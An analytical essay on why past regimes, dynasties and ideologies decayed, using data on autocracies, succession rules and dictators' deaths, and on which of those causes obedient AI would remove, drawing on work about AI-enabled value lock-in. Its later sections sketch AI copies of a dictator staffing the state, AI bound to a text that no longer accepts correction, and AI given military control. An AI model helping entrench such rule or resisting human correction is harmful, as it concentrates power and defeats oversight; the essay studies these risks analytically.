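# Why past regimes and ideologies decayed, and which of the causes obedient AI would remove

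## What it takes to keep a regime or an ideology going

Rulers have often tried to make their power or their ideology permanent. Adolf Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, from 1933 until Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies destroyed it, and the Communist Party governed the Soviet Union for a little over seventy years. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a survey by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concludes that no oppressive regime has yet lasted in unchanging form for more than a century or so.

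A few causes recur in these failures. New rulers changed course, or heirs lacked the founders' conviction. Officials bent the doctrine, stole, or told the ruler what he wanted to hear. Allies launched coups, soldiers refused to shoot, and foreigners invaded. Sometimes people saw that life was better abroad. Most of these causes arise because rulers depend on people who have their own aims. Artificial intelligence (AI) might end that dependence. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that sufficiently capable AI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed values for millions of years. If obedient machines took over the work of administrators, soldiers and police, which of the old causes of decay would remain?

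### Leaders, regimes and ideologies

A leader's tenure is the time one person spends in power. A regime is the group in power and the rules by which it governs, and it can outlive any one leader. An ideology is the doctrine or set of values that a regime or church says it follows. Ideological continuity means that the doctrine still guides what people do, not just that its name and books survive.

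A leader and a regime can each outlast the other. In Egypt, Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat in the hope of ending his secular regime, but Hosni Mubarak, an officer from Sadat's inner circle, replaced him, and the same group went on governing by the same basic rules (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014, *New Data Set*). In Iran, Mohammad Reza Shah kept his throne through the coup of 1953, but the country went from having an elected prime minister with real power to being a personal monarchy. *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) therefore counts two regimes under the same shah.

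China's regime outlived much of its doctrine. After Mao Zedong, the Communist Party accepted capitalism and opened the economy while keeping the political system closed, as Anna Grzymala-Busse discusses in Majalla's *Paths to Power*. A doctrine can also outlast the state that adopted it. The emperor Theodosius made Nicene Christianity the official faith of the Roman empire in 380. Within a century the western empire had collapsed, but the church kept teaching the creed.

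Scholars often use evidence about one of these things as if it concerned another. Geddes and colleagues calculate that using leaders' tenure to measure how long regimes last underestimates the durability of autocracies by about half. Counting the years until a country becomes democratic overestimates it by 100 percent, because one dictatorship often follows another. In a well-known example they cite, Adam Przeworski and his co-authors concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. But their data recorded only unbroken stretches of autocracy, so if a crisis replaced one dictatorship with another, the change would not have appeared. They had shown only that crises do not make democracy more likely.

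Ideological change is even harder to find in such data. Geddes and colleagues classify regimes by who can become leader and who can decide policy, and by those criteria China's turn to the market was not a change of regime. How long a regime survives is therefore weak evidence of whether its doctrine lasted.

### How long autocracies last, and how they end

Geddes and colleagues identified all 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They count a regime as ended when its opponents win an election and take office, when someone overthrows it by force and governs by different rules, or when the ruling group itself changes who can lead or make decisions.

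The median autocratic regime lasted 14 years, and the average leader lasted about seven before he was ousted. About 45 percent of leadership changes also ended the regime, so a dictatorship survived the loss of its dictator more often than not. More than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, which means that fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

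How long a regime lasts depends heavily on its kind. Monarchies failed at a rate of about 2 percent a year, though there were only 19 of them, while regimes ruled by a group of officers failed at about 13 percent a year. The median life was eight years both for these military regimes and for personalist regimes, where one man controls policy and appointments. Autocracies built on a dominant party last about twice as long as those without one, according to a later book by the same three scholars, which Grzymala-Busse reviews in Majalla.

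At the monarchies' failure rate of 2 percent a year, a regime's chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.98 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 600 million. For an even chance, the rate would have to be about 0.07 percent a year, nearly thirty times lower. This calculation understates an old regime's chances, because it assumes a constant rate and regimes are most fragile when young. The causes of decay still need separate treatment, because a ruler who wants permanence has to remove almost all of them. If just one remains and ends regimes at a rate of 1 percent a year, it will more likely than not end his within seventy years.

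About a third of autocracies end in coups and about a quarter in elections, according to Grzymala-Busse's review in Majalla. In data from Geddes and colleagues, some kind of force ended more than 80 percent of personalist regimes and more than 60 percent of dominant-party regimes. Military rulers more often negotiated their exit.

Djuve and colleagues cover a longer period, from 1789 to 2016, and more than 1,900 regimes, including democracies and colonies. Coups of all kinds, taken together, are the most common ending. The largest single category, just ahead of military coups, is change guided by the people in charge, a broad category that includes monarchies that became republics and colonies that received self-rule. Obedient soldiers might stop a coup, but they would not stop a transformation that their own commander had ordered.

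A leader's natural death is the rarest way for a regime to end in the same data. But "Why Dictatorships Fall", a chapter of the later book (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2018), finds that a dictator's death is especially likely to cause a crisis if he had concentrated great power in his own hands. Both findings can hold if a death starts a struggle that ends some years later in a coup or a reform.

All these numbers depend on what counts as a new regime. Djuve and colleagues count smaller changes as a new regime, and find 925 regimes, while the older data set has 280 autocratic regimes and 207 democratic episodes. The median of 14 years comes from one reasonable definition, and a stricter definition of continuity would shorten it.

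### The chain from ruler to population

No ruler governs alone. He needs the support of his closest allies, the ruling elite, to stay in power. Geddes and colleagues describe such a leadership group as the few people who actually make the most important decisions, and observe that formal rules rarely determine who belongs to it. Officials carry out policy, apply the doctrine to particular cases and report back. Enforcers, meaning soldiers, police and guards, use or threaten force when people do not comply. The population may obey, evade or revolt.

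Suppose a ruler whose creed is equality orders every village to give up a tenth of its harvest to feed the poor. The order can fail at any point along the chain:

- **The ruler.** He dies, and his successor cancels the order. Or the successor keeps it as a ceremony, because he grew up in a palace and the creed means little to him.
- **The elite.** Landowning ministers, who stand to lose most, put someone else on the throne.
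- **The officials.** They rule that orchards do not count as harvest. They keep part of the grain and report full granaries.
- **The enforcers.** The army sends a company to a village that will not pay, and the soldiers refuse to fire on it.
- **The population and the outside world.** Villagers hear that people across the border eat better and pay less, or the neighbouring king invades.

A ruler relies on the same officials to carry out orders and to report the results. A fault among them therefore causes an order to fail and also keeps the ruler from learning that it failed.

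AI systems could most obviously replace officials and enforcers. That would also weaken the elite, whose power over the ruler rests largely on the ministries and regiments it commands. It would not by itself change the position of the ruler, who would still be one person giving the orders and would one day be succeeded by another.

### Obedient AI, and what it obeys

AI systems are computer programs that learn from large amounts of data to do work that used to need a human mind. They draft documents, assess claims, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on their own. Obedient AI means AI systems that follow the orders of a particular person or body (the controller), accept the controller's corrections and can be copied without loss.

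Obedient AI would give a ruler advantages he has never had from human servants. It would lack the competing desires of human officials, among which Finnveden and colleagues mention survival, status and sexuality. If an AI system behaved wrongly, a ruler whose correction it accepted could alter it or switch it off without a struggle. He could copy a system that had worked well in one office into ten thousand others. He could also store an unchanged copy and start it again decades later, whereas a human official has to train a replacement who will never be quite the same.

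*AGI and Lock-in* assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can perform all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With AGI, an institution could automate every task on which its survival depends. Finnveden and his co-authors acknowledge that nobody has yet solved alignment, the problem of controlling what AI systems do and aim at. Still, it makes sense to assume first that AI would be obedient and consider how much that would help a ruler. If it would help him little, whether alignment can be solved matters much less for the survival of regimes.

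The effect of obedient AI depends largely on whether it obeys a person or a fixed text. Systems that obey a person follow him when he changes his mind, and they obey whoever controls them next. Systems bound to a text, such as a constitution or a scripture, would keep applying it whatever the current ruler wanted. In China after Mao, AI officials who obeyed his successors would have carried out the market reforms promptly and without complaint, whereas AI officials bound to his writings would have blocked them.

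Obedience to a person thus protects that person's power, while obedience to an office, whoever holds it, protects the regime. To protect the ideology, a founder needs something closer to obedience to a text, but then neither he nor his successors can order an exception or correct a mistake in the text. Such an AI system is obedient only in a restricted sense, because it no longer accepts correction from a living controller.

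Texts also leave out cases that their writers did not foresee. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, whose writers recorded too little of their views for anyone now to determine what they would have thought about the moral dilemmas that new technologies raise. AI might help with this problem. Founders could spend a long time talking a system through the doctrine, its purpose and its hard cases, and then store a snapshot of the system. Later generations could run the snapshot and ask it about a case that no one had imagined, and digital error correction could keep the stored copy exact. No church or party has ever had an interpreter that was taught by the founders and did not age. Its answers would depend on how well it understood what the founders meant, and no founder would be alive to check them.

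### Lock-in and the four sources of past instability

Lock-in is a state in which some feature of society, such as its ruling values, is very likely to last for a very long time. Finnveden and colleagues date lock-in to the point when the feature's long-run future, until then notably uncertain, narrows to far fewer realistic outcomes. They prefer this to calling a feature locked in when it is almost impossible to change, because that definition leaves unclear who would be unable to change it. They discuss what would be feasible and largely leave aside how likely it is. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a totalitarian regime that lasts indefinitely below 1 percent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation.

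Lock-in need not be bad, since a durable order could protect basic human rights or a ban on weapons of mass destruction. Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be necessary to keep worse values from becoming permanent. They see merit in institutions that change only in response to a few accepted pressures, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Short-lived regimes can also do great harm. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's people in its four years in power.

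Against the hope, or fear, that anything could last so long stands the whole record of failure. *AGI and Lock-in* answers it by listing four reasons why the governments of sovereign states have not been stable, and asking whether each must persist:

- **Foreign intervention.** Invasion ended Hitler's Reich and the Aztec empire. The authors reply that foreign powers would cease to matter in a highly unified world, for instance under a world government.
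- **Ageing and death.** Successors see things differently from the leaders they replace; the economist Bryan Caplan regards this as the main source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and China. AI systems need not age, and medicine might stop ageing in humans.
- **New technology and social change.** Agriculture packed people together and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. This pressure would end once no major technologies remained to invent, and perhaps sooner if one coalition already dominated.
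- **Internal rebellion.** Some rebellions succeed because the army or the security forces join in or stand aside. Aligned AI in place of human supporters would eliminate these. Others succeed against a regime whose supporters stay loyal, and to prevent those it would need overwhelming superiority over its population.

The paper does not present the list as exhaustive, and it concludes only that past instability is not strong evidence that stability will remain impossible. That seems right. Every regime on record relied on mortal people with interests of their own, so the failures of those regimes are weak evidence about a regime that would not rely on such people.

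But in this argument, obedience alone directly addresses only mutinies and coups that need soldiers. Foreign rivals stop being a threat only if one power comes to dominate the world. Death stops being a threat only if rulers stop ageing or hand their authority to a machine, which goes far beyond acquiring loyal servants. The list also does not separately include officials who reinterpret the doctrine or deceive the ruler, or heirs who stop believing, although these can cause a regime to lose its purpose while it remains in power.

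There are four possible verdicts on each cause of decay. Obedient AI *removes* a cause that can no longer operate once machines do the work. It *weakens* a cause that would still operate, but less often or with less effect. It *leaves* a cause that never depended on disobedient servants. It *makes worse* a cause to which it adds force, for example by carrying out a ruler's mistaken order faster and more completely than people would have. The verdict may differ for the leader, the regime and the ideology, and may depend on whether the systems obey a person or a text.

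## Succession and rulers who changed course

Every ruler eventually dies or loses power. If rivals fight over the succession, the regime may not survive. Even a peaceful succession can end an ideology, because the new ruler may want something different. Some rulers have also changed their regime's doctrine themselves while secure in power.

### The dilemma of naming an heir

An heir has a motive to remove the ruler because he gains if the ruler dies or falls early. His position also attracts followers, who over time give him the means to do so. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem.

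A ruler who names no successor has a different problem. His ministers and generals support him because they expect him to keep rewarding them. As he ages, they see that his death will end this arrangement and start a struggle whose winner will probably get rid of the losers. Most of them would rather keep the regime going, but without an heir they have no obvious person to unite behind. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, call this the coordination problem. It may tempt someone to launch a coup early, because others tend to support whoever takes power first.

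Kendall-Taylor and Frantz observe in *After Putin* (2022) that most autocrats avoid naming a successor. A successor may turn on the ruler who picked him. Nursultan Nazarbayev resigned as president of Kazakhstan in 2019 after 29 years, handed the office to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, whom he had chosen, and kept much of his influence as chairman of the Security Council. In January 2022, amid mass protests, Tokayev forced him out of that post too and arrested his allies, while the Kazakh elite hurried to declare their loyalty to the new president. The elite may also object to the heir. In Zimbabwe the army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing for his wife to succeed him.

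In *The Khrushchev Succession Problem*, Myron Rush argued that a coming succession crisis influences a dictatorship for years in advance.

### Eldest sons, brothers and elected kings

The economist Gordon Tullock argued that primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, eases both problems. The elite knows who comes next, and the heir is usually a generation younger than the king, so he has time to wait. A brother of about the king's age has less reason to wait for a natural death, because he may then reign for only a few years or not at all.

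Kokkonen and Sundell tested this on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800. Two other systems were common. In elective monarchies the nobles chose the king, usually from within the royal family, partly because they wanted a capable leader in war. Under brother succession, most common in Slavic states, the throne passed from brother to brother before reaching the next generation. This kept a supply of adult commanders ready, but it also meant that the king's heirs were nearly his own age.

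In the main count, a monarch is classed as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war. The narrower count comes from an older reference work, which leaves out almost all murders and deaths in civil war.

| | Primogeniture | Election | Brother succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
| Deposed, main count | 16% | 49% | 57% |
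| Deposed, narrower count | 8% | 21% | 43% |
| Average reign in years | 21.6 | 12.4 | 9.1 |
| Average age gap to successor in years | 22.3 | 15.3 | 9.6 |

These percentages understate the difference, because kings under primogeniture reigned longer, which gave their rivals more time to depose them. With controls only for trends over time, the risk of deposition at any given point in a reign was 75 percent lower under primogeniture than under election. With controls for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, it was 63 percent lower.

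Perhaps only kings who were already strong could impose primogeniture. Kokkonen and Sundell tested this by comparing each state only with itself, so the result depended on the 12 states that changed their succession rule. The hazard was still 66 percent lower under primogeniture than under election. Permanent differences between states therefore cannot explain the result, but a dynasty might have adopted primogeniture just as it was growing stronger for other reasons.

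Monarchs succeeded by a brother were four to six times as likely to have lost the throne by force as monarchs succeeded by a son. That fits Tullock's argument, but the comparison is partly circular, since a usurper who kills a king rarely gives the crown to the king's son. Kokkonen and Sundell conclude that a ruler is safer with no clear heir than with one of his own age, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for primogeniture. After adding controls, they found a clear difference between brother succession and election within states but not, by their main count, across states.

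Primogeniture also put children and incompetents on the throne. At first, foreign enemies were more likely to depose kings under this system, and it became an advantage only after two or three centuries. Of the 19 states that had primogeniture throughout the period, ten survived to the end and only one, Mallorca, fell to conquest. All 11 that kept election or brother succession throughout lost their independence, nine of them to invaders.

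A good rule of succession can remove much of the danger to a ruler and perhaps to his state. It does little to preserve an ideology, because a rule such as primogeniture selects the next king by birth, whatever he believes.

### The papacy, an office without heirs

The Catholic Church chose a system without an heir. Popes may not marry, and the cardinals elect each new pope, usually an elderly man from among themselves, so a cardinal who loses one election can hope for another within a few years. The church also changed its election rules in response to failures. It required a two-thirds majority from 1179, and in 1274, after a vacancy of almost three years, it ordered cardinals to be locked in together until they agreed.

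The system broke down in 1378. The cardinals elected Urban VI while a crowd in Rome demanded an Italian pope. Within months most of them had turned against him. They declared that they had voted in fear, so the election was invalid, and chose another pope, Clement VII, who settled in Avignon. Europe's kings took sides, and when each pope died, his supporters elected a successor. In 1409 a council at Pisa elected a new pope to replace both rivals, but neither gave way, so the church had three popes. The Western Schism ended only in 1417, after the Council of Constance had removed all three claimants and Martin V was elected.

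For 39 years the church had no agreed ruler, yet the rival popes taught the same creed. Priests, bishops and universities kept working under whichever pope their king recognised. A succession crisis can split a regime but leave its doctrine almost unchanged if the doctrine depends more on texts and teachers than on the ruler.

### Does a dictator's death bring down his regime?

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession was the great weakness of twentieth-century totalitarianism and the key to how long such regimes last. In *What the Future Holds*, he points out that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao. He therefore most fears technology that would help solve the problem of succession. In a post for Econlib (2010), he blames the Soviet collapse on half-hearted communists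 like Mikhail Gorbachev. He argues that Stalin, in the same position, would have murdered a few million people and stayed in power.

The record of dictators' deaths seems to contradict him. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) concludes that death in office, unlike most changes of leader, does not create an opening for regime change. Their Good Authority article, *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, covers all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes from 1946 to 2012. After these deaths, 87 percent of regimes were intact the following year and 76 percent were still in power five years later. After other exits, such as coups, revolts and term limits, only 43 percent survived the first year and 32 percent survived five. Coups occurred in the same year as 6 percent of the deaths and 32 percent of the other exits.

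Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute this to the elite's interests. The people around a dictator who dies in office chose to support him and benefited from it. They stand to lose their privileges if they fight over the succession, so they usually agree on a successor. When Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in 2016, the constitution gave power to the chairman of the Senate, but the elite passed it smoothly to the prime minister. Collapse was more likely where one man had left every institution weak. Of highly personalised dictatorships, 22 percent collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6 percent of those with a strong party or other established institutions.

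Comparing death with the other ways dictators lose power makes it look less harmful to the regime than it is. People who overthrow a dictator often want to end his regime too, which helps explain why few regimes survive a revolt. A dictator who dies in office after 16 years, the average for this group, has already defeated or outlasted his rivals.

A more informative comparison is with how often regimes fall in ordinary times. If half of all autocratic regimes fall within 14 years, and the rate is constant, the risk is about 5 percent in one year and 22 percent in five. After a leader's natural death, 13 percent of regimes were gone by the following year and 24 percent within five years. On this rough calculation, a leader's death more than doubles the immediate risk that the regime falls but adds little over five years. The true effect may be larger, because a regime whose leader has lasted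 16 years should already be safer than average.

None of this quite refutes Caplan. His claim is about a handful of totalitarian states, and much of it is about how they governed and what their leaders were willing to do. The Communist Party ruled the Soviet Union for 38 years after Stalin's death and still rules China. In both countries the regime survived the succession, but later leaders changed its policies.

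### The regime survives and the policy changes

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2003) measures how much difference a leader makes by studying 57 leaders' deaths from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. A leader's effect on growth is normally hard to measure because a bad economy can itself bring down a leader. But the timing of a heart attack or a plane crash has little to do with the economy, so a change in growth around such a death is probably due to the change of leader. Growth shifted after the deaths of autocrats but not of democratic leaders, and it rose by about 3 percent after the deaths of highly autocratic leaders. The deaths of autocrats were also followed, on average, by small moves towards democracy.

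Mozambique is a clear case. Samora Machel set up a one-party communist state in 1975 and nationalised all land, and a guerrilla war began. The economy shrank by an average of 7.7 percent a year until he died in 1986. His foreign minister, Joaquim Chissano, succeeded him and abandoned much of his programme. Chissano turned to the free market, sought peace with the guerrillas and allowed other parties. Growth then averaged 2.4 percent a year. In Taiwan, by contrast, Chiang Kai-shek's son succeeded him in 1975 with no visible change in growth. A successor who closely resembles the dead ruler may change little.

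Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that repression also tends to ease in the five years after an autocrat leaves, most of all after a personalist ruler who held power for twenty years or more. They suggest that the easing may be partly a return to normal, since such rulers usually become more repressive towards the end.

The best-known case is Nikita Khrushchev's speech of February 1956, three years after Stalin's death. In a closed session of the party's Twentieth Congress, he told the delegates that Stalin had built a cult around himself and destroyed loyal communists on false charges. The party had taught for decades that Stalin was the great interpreter of Marx and Lenin, and it remained in power after its leader attacked him.

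In China the change went further. By Jones and Olken's figures, growth averaged 1.6 percent a year from 1950 to 1978 and 6.3 percent afterwards. The party gave up collective farming and much of its planned economy, but it kept Mao's portrait on Tiananmen Gate.

In *A Hard Act to Follow*, the historian Joseph Torigian (2023) accepts that both successions produced more reform-minded leaders, but denies that they won because of their policies. In an interview with Kuo (2022), *Elite Power Struggles After Stalin and Mao*, he says that prestige, old grudges, compromising material and control of the armed forces decided these struggles.

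Torigian's main evidence from China concerns Hua Guofeng, whom Mao chose as his successor. Torigian argues that Hua supported the main early reforms and consulted his colleagues more than Deng did, although the usual account makes him a dogmatic Maoist who stood in the way of reform. But Hua had joined the revolution much later than Deng and had far less standing with the army. Deng bent the party's rules to push him out, and at one point met dozens of people while Hua was abroad. Hua could have fought back but chose not to, because he had seen what infighting did to the party.

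Torigian gives a similar account of Moscow in Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is*. Most of the leadership already agreed that they had to move away from Stalin's methods and say something about him, if only to explain why they were clearing his victims' names. Later in 1956 the party issued an official judgement that put Stalin's achievements first. When Khrushchev's rivals tried to remove him in 1957, he was defending Stalin's legacy, and they complained that he was making himself a new dictator. Khrushchev had taken part in Stalin's crimes himself, but he won because the secret police had supplied documents about his rivals' part in them, and Marshal Zhukov, who controlled the army, used the documents against the rivals.

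If Torigian is right, Mao's death mattered more than who succeeded him, because either Hua or Deng would have begun to reform, though perhaps at a different speed. Much of the elite, and by some signs Mao himself, already thought the Cultural Revolution had been a disaster. In 1975 Mao asked Deng to repair the damage, then grew alarmed when Deng seemed to be going too far. Nobody could overrule Mao while he lived. Jones and Olken's method shows that an autocrat's death changes policy, but it cannot separate the effect of the successor's own ideas from the effect of losing a ruler who could block change.

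A founder who wants his doctrine to last might choose a loyal heir, as Mao tried to do, and still fail if the heir and everyone around him have privately concluded that the doctrine is not working.

### Rulers who changed the doctrine themselves

A ruler can also abandon the doctrine he inherited. In the fourteenth century BC the pharaoh Akhenaten gave up Egypt's traditional gods for the sun disc, the Aten. He built a new capital for the Aten and sent workmen to cut the name of the god Amun out of monuments. He reigned for about 17 years. Tutankhamun came to the throne soon afterwards as a child, and under him the court restored the old cults. Later kings pulled down Akhenaten's temples and left him out of their lists of rulers.

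The Roman emperor Julian, a nephew of Constantine, grew up as a Christian but turned to the old gods. After he became sole emperor in 361, he reopened temples, took privileges away from the clergy and tried to stop Christians from teaching classical literature. He died on campaign in Persia in 363. The army chose a Christian, Jovian, to replace him, and no pagan again ruled the whole empire.

Both men controlled the state but could not replace everyone who held the older belief. Egypt still had people who knew the rites of Amun, and the empire still had its bishops and congregations, so each ruler's successors could restore the earlier religion after he died.

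Gorbachev's changes outlasted his rule because they destroyed the institution that might have reversed them, the Soviet Communist Party. He became its leader in 1985 and meant to revive socialism. Under the slogans glasnost (openness) and perestroika (restructuring), he relaxed censorship and gave state enterprises more freedom. In 1989 he allowed contested elections, and in 1990 he gave up the party's constitutional monopoly on power. By then the party had lost control of several republics and of the public debate. Eight hardliners tried and failed to seize power in August 1991, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of the year.

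ChinaFile's 1991 essay *The Anatomy of Collapse* compares the Soviet plotters with the eight hardliners who had tried to save communism in Beijing two years earlier. Deng, China's chief reformer, sided with the hardliners and had just enough authority to bring a divided army with him. Gorbachev did not join the plotters, and the essay suggests that the Soviet system might have survived if he had. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan reads Gorbachev as a cautious careerist who did not see how dangerous his reforms were until only mass killing could have kept him in power, and who was too squeamish for that.

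Nobody can test what would have happened if Gorbachev had changed sides, but the reforms certainly came from the top, through the ordinary chain of command. The party discipline that had protected the doctrine against everyone else helped the party's leader dismantle it.

### Who would inherit command of obedient AI?

AI systems would not need rewards after the ruler's death. If they did the work of officials and enforcers, a dying ruler would no longer have to reassure thousands of people that his successor would keep paying them. That would remove most of the coordination problem, though he would still have to reassure the people he depended on, such as his relatives, a few allies and the engineers who could get into the systems.

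When a ruler died, someone would still have to inherit the power to give the AI systems orders. If he left no instructions for the succession, the systems might stop, keep following his old orders, or obey whoever got the passwords first. His relatives and ministers would then fight over access to the systems, as earlier claimants fought over regiments.

An heir who already had full control of an AI army would be more dangerous to a ruler than any crown prince, because the heir would need no one's agreement and could seize power within hours. Khrushchev needed Zhukov, Deng needed the army, and Tokayev needed the elite to change sides. Any of these supporters could have refused, and persuading them took time, during which the ruler might have found out.

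The ruler could order the AI systems to ignore the heir until the ruler's death. But a ruler may also fall into a coma or lose his mind, so someone must have the authority to declare him unfit, and whoever has that authority can depose him. And an heir who gets command only when the ruler dies still has a reason to kill him.

A secret will might work better. In the 1720s the Yongzheng emperor of China wrote down his chosen heir's name and had it kept in a sealed box in the palace until his death. No prince could be sure that he was the heir, so none had a special reason to hasten the emperor's death. But with any such arrangement, powerful people may ignore a dead ruler's wishes. Obedient AI could enforce them by keeping the name secret, announcing it at the right moment and refusing to serve anyone else. That might solve both the crown-prince problem and the coordination problem better than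 primogeniture did, provided that nobody could read or change the stored name.

Obedience to an office would not settle every dispute over who holds it. In 1378 the same cardinals elected two rival popes. AI guards loyal to the lawful pope would have had to decide whether votes cast in fear were valid, or obey someone who claimed the right to decide.

So obedient AI makes succession less of a threat to the regime if the rules of access hold, but more of one if an heir can gain access early. AI that obeys a person makes succession a greater threat to the ideology. Gorbachev's opponents could not have used AI soldiers who obeyed only him, so they would have had even less chance of stopping his reforms. Such soldiers would have carried out a massacre if he had ordered one, but on Caplan's account he lacked the will to give the order.

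Obedient AI could also make a ruler's change of course harder to undo. Akhenaten's workmen missed many inscriptions when erasing the old gods' names, and people still remembered the old rites. AI that ran the schools, archives and printing presses could remove a doctrine far more thoroughly and leave the next ruler much less to restore.

### Three ways to avoid a succession

A ruler who did not age would not need an heir. Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, used data on political leaders to estimate how much longer authoritarian rulers would last if they stopped ageing. In an interview published by Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war*, he said they would gain only about four years in power on average, on top of roughly 12. He said most dictators fall to the dangerous people around them long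 before old age would remove them.

Caplan had told the same podcast that an immortal Stalin would have had an 80 percent chance of still ruling Russia in 2018. For that to be true, his risk of losing power would have to average only about 0.3 percent a year over the 65 years after his actual death. Sandberg's average of 16 years implies a risk of about 6 percent a year, which would have given Stalin a chance of between 1 and 2 percent. But Sandberg's average includes many weak dictators who fell within a few years, whereas Stalin had already killed or frightened everyone who might have replaced him. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz find that in the years after the Cold War, half of the personalist rulers who had been in power for twenty years and had reached 65 died in office.

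Sandberg's estimate also assumes that dictators would still depend on human allies and soldiers, which obedient AI might change. If the risk of losing power is constant, an average of 12 years in power means a yearly risk of about 8 percent, with about 2 points from ageing and about 6 from everything else. If obedient AI removed nine-tenths of those other risks, rulers would last about 37 years on average if they aged and about 160 if they did not. Ending ageing would then add more than a century instead of four years. The numbers are crude, since the risk of death rises steeply with age, but they show how the two technologies together could extend a ruler's time in power far more than either would alone.

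An ageless ruler could still change his mind, as Gorbachev did, and would have much more time to do so. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) suggests that people may one day be able to alter their own beliefs and preferences precisely, and that a zealot might use this ability to make his faith unshakeable. For biological humans, this would require a far better understanding of the brain than anyone has now.

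A ruler could also leave behind an AI system that imitates him. Forethought imagines Stalin in the 1950s training an AI to closely imitate his personality, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. It argues that such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. By Tullock's reasoning, an imitation would even make a good heir while the ruler was alive, because a machine that does not age can wait as long as necessary to take over.

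But an exact copy of Stalin would be as unwilling as Stalin was to take orders from a colleague. Thousands of copies, each convinced that it should rule, might distrust one another as much as the members of the real Politburo did. To prevent this, the designer would have to make the copies loyal to one of them or to a shared goal, and then they would no longer be exact copies. An exact copy would also keep the ruler's capacity to change his mind when things went wrong. A copy of Mao might have seen, as Mao apparently did, that the Cultural Revolution had failed.

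The third way is to let AI enforce a text, so that nobody inherits supreme command. Forethought describes how this might work with a constitution. The founders would train an AI system to understand the constitution and pursue its enforcement as a goal. They would give it control of the military and police systems, and store copies of it in several places. They or the system itself could later restart an original copy to check that newer systems had kept the same goals.

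This is the only one of the three that protects the doctrine from the ruler as well as from his heirs, so rulers may not want it. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz cite research by Kristin McKie which found that, between 1975 and 2018, about a third of leaders who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to get round the limit, and about half of those succeeded. A founder who kept a way to override the text would have to leave that power to somebody, which would bring back the crown-prince problem, or destroy it before he died, which would make his mistakes permanent too. If such a system had been bound to Machel's programme in Mozambique, Chissano could not have abandoned the programme, however long the economy went on shrinking.

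## Founders, heirs and the loss of conviction between generations

Even if a ruler settles the succession, his regime's ideology can still decay, because the people who serve under him must also be replaced. Those who fought for the regime retire, and their successors, who grew up under it, lack the experience that made the founders loyal.

### Ibn Khaldun's three generations

The classic account of this decline comes from Ibn Khaldun, a North African scholar who served several rival courts. In 1377 he wrote a long introduction to a history of the world, available in abridged English as *The Muqaddimah* (1967). His central idea is *asabiyya*, which the Schumacher Center for a New Economics translates as solidarity, group feeling or group consciousness. Desert tribes have a lot of it because nobody in the desert can defend himself alone. A poor tribe with strong group feeling can therefore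 conquer a larger, richer settled population and found a dynasty.

In Ibn Khaldun's account, the first generation of a dynasty keeps its desert habits and shares power and glory. The second lives in the city, where one man takes the glory for himself and the rest grow used to obeying him, though they still remember how their fathers lived. The third has forgotten desert life and cannot defend itself, so the ruler hires outsiders to fight. ZNetwork's *The Political Economy of Ibn Khaldun’s Philosophy of History in the Muqaddimah* describes how the dynasty also overtaxes its subjects to pay for luxury, until a new group of invaders overthrows it.

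Ibn Khaldun gives a dynasty three generations of forty years each, or 120 years in all. He supports the forty-year figure with the story of the Israelites, who wandered in the desert for that long after leaving Egypt. In his reading, this was long enough for the generation that had known slavery to die and a tougher one to grow up. So he thought hardship could build solidarity as quickly as comfort destroyed it.

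If he is right, a dynasty should become more likely to fall as it ages. But modern autocracies are most fragile when young, and half of them fall while many of their founders are still in office. The loss of conviction between generations cannot explain those failures and can only matter to the minority of regimes that survive their early years.

Dynasties that lasted much longer than 120 years also count against Ibn Khaldun's theory. The Ottomans, who long forbade their slave soldiers to marry, ruled for about six centuries. Ibn Khaldun allows that a decrepit dynasty may survive if nobody attacks it, but that makes his theory hard to refute, since any old dynasty might be a decrepit one that nobody has attacked. It would be fairer to test solidarity directly, by asking whether the founders' grandchildren are less willing to take risks for one another and whether comfort is the reason.

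### Revolutionaries and their successors

Levitsky and Way (2022), in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, describe a modern parallel. They identify twenty autocracies since 1900 that came out of a social revolution, in which a mass movement violently overthrew the old regime, the state collapsed and the victors tried to remake society. Of these, 71 percent survived thirty years or more, compared with 19 percent of other autocracies. If failure rates were constant, about 1 percent of revolutionary regimes would have failed each year, compared with more than 5 percent of the others.

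They attribute this durability to the violence that followed the revolutions. The new rulers seized property, attacked churches or threatened their neighbours, and 17 of the 20 revolutions led to a civil or foreign war. Four of the regimes soon lost such a war and fell. Most of the rest survived, with leaders who treated defection as treason, an army built by the revolutionaries, and few organised rivals. In Algeria, Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, the revolutionaries backed away from confrontation, and their regimes suffered more coups and splits.

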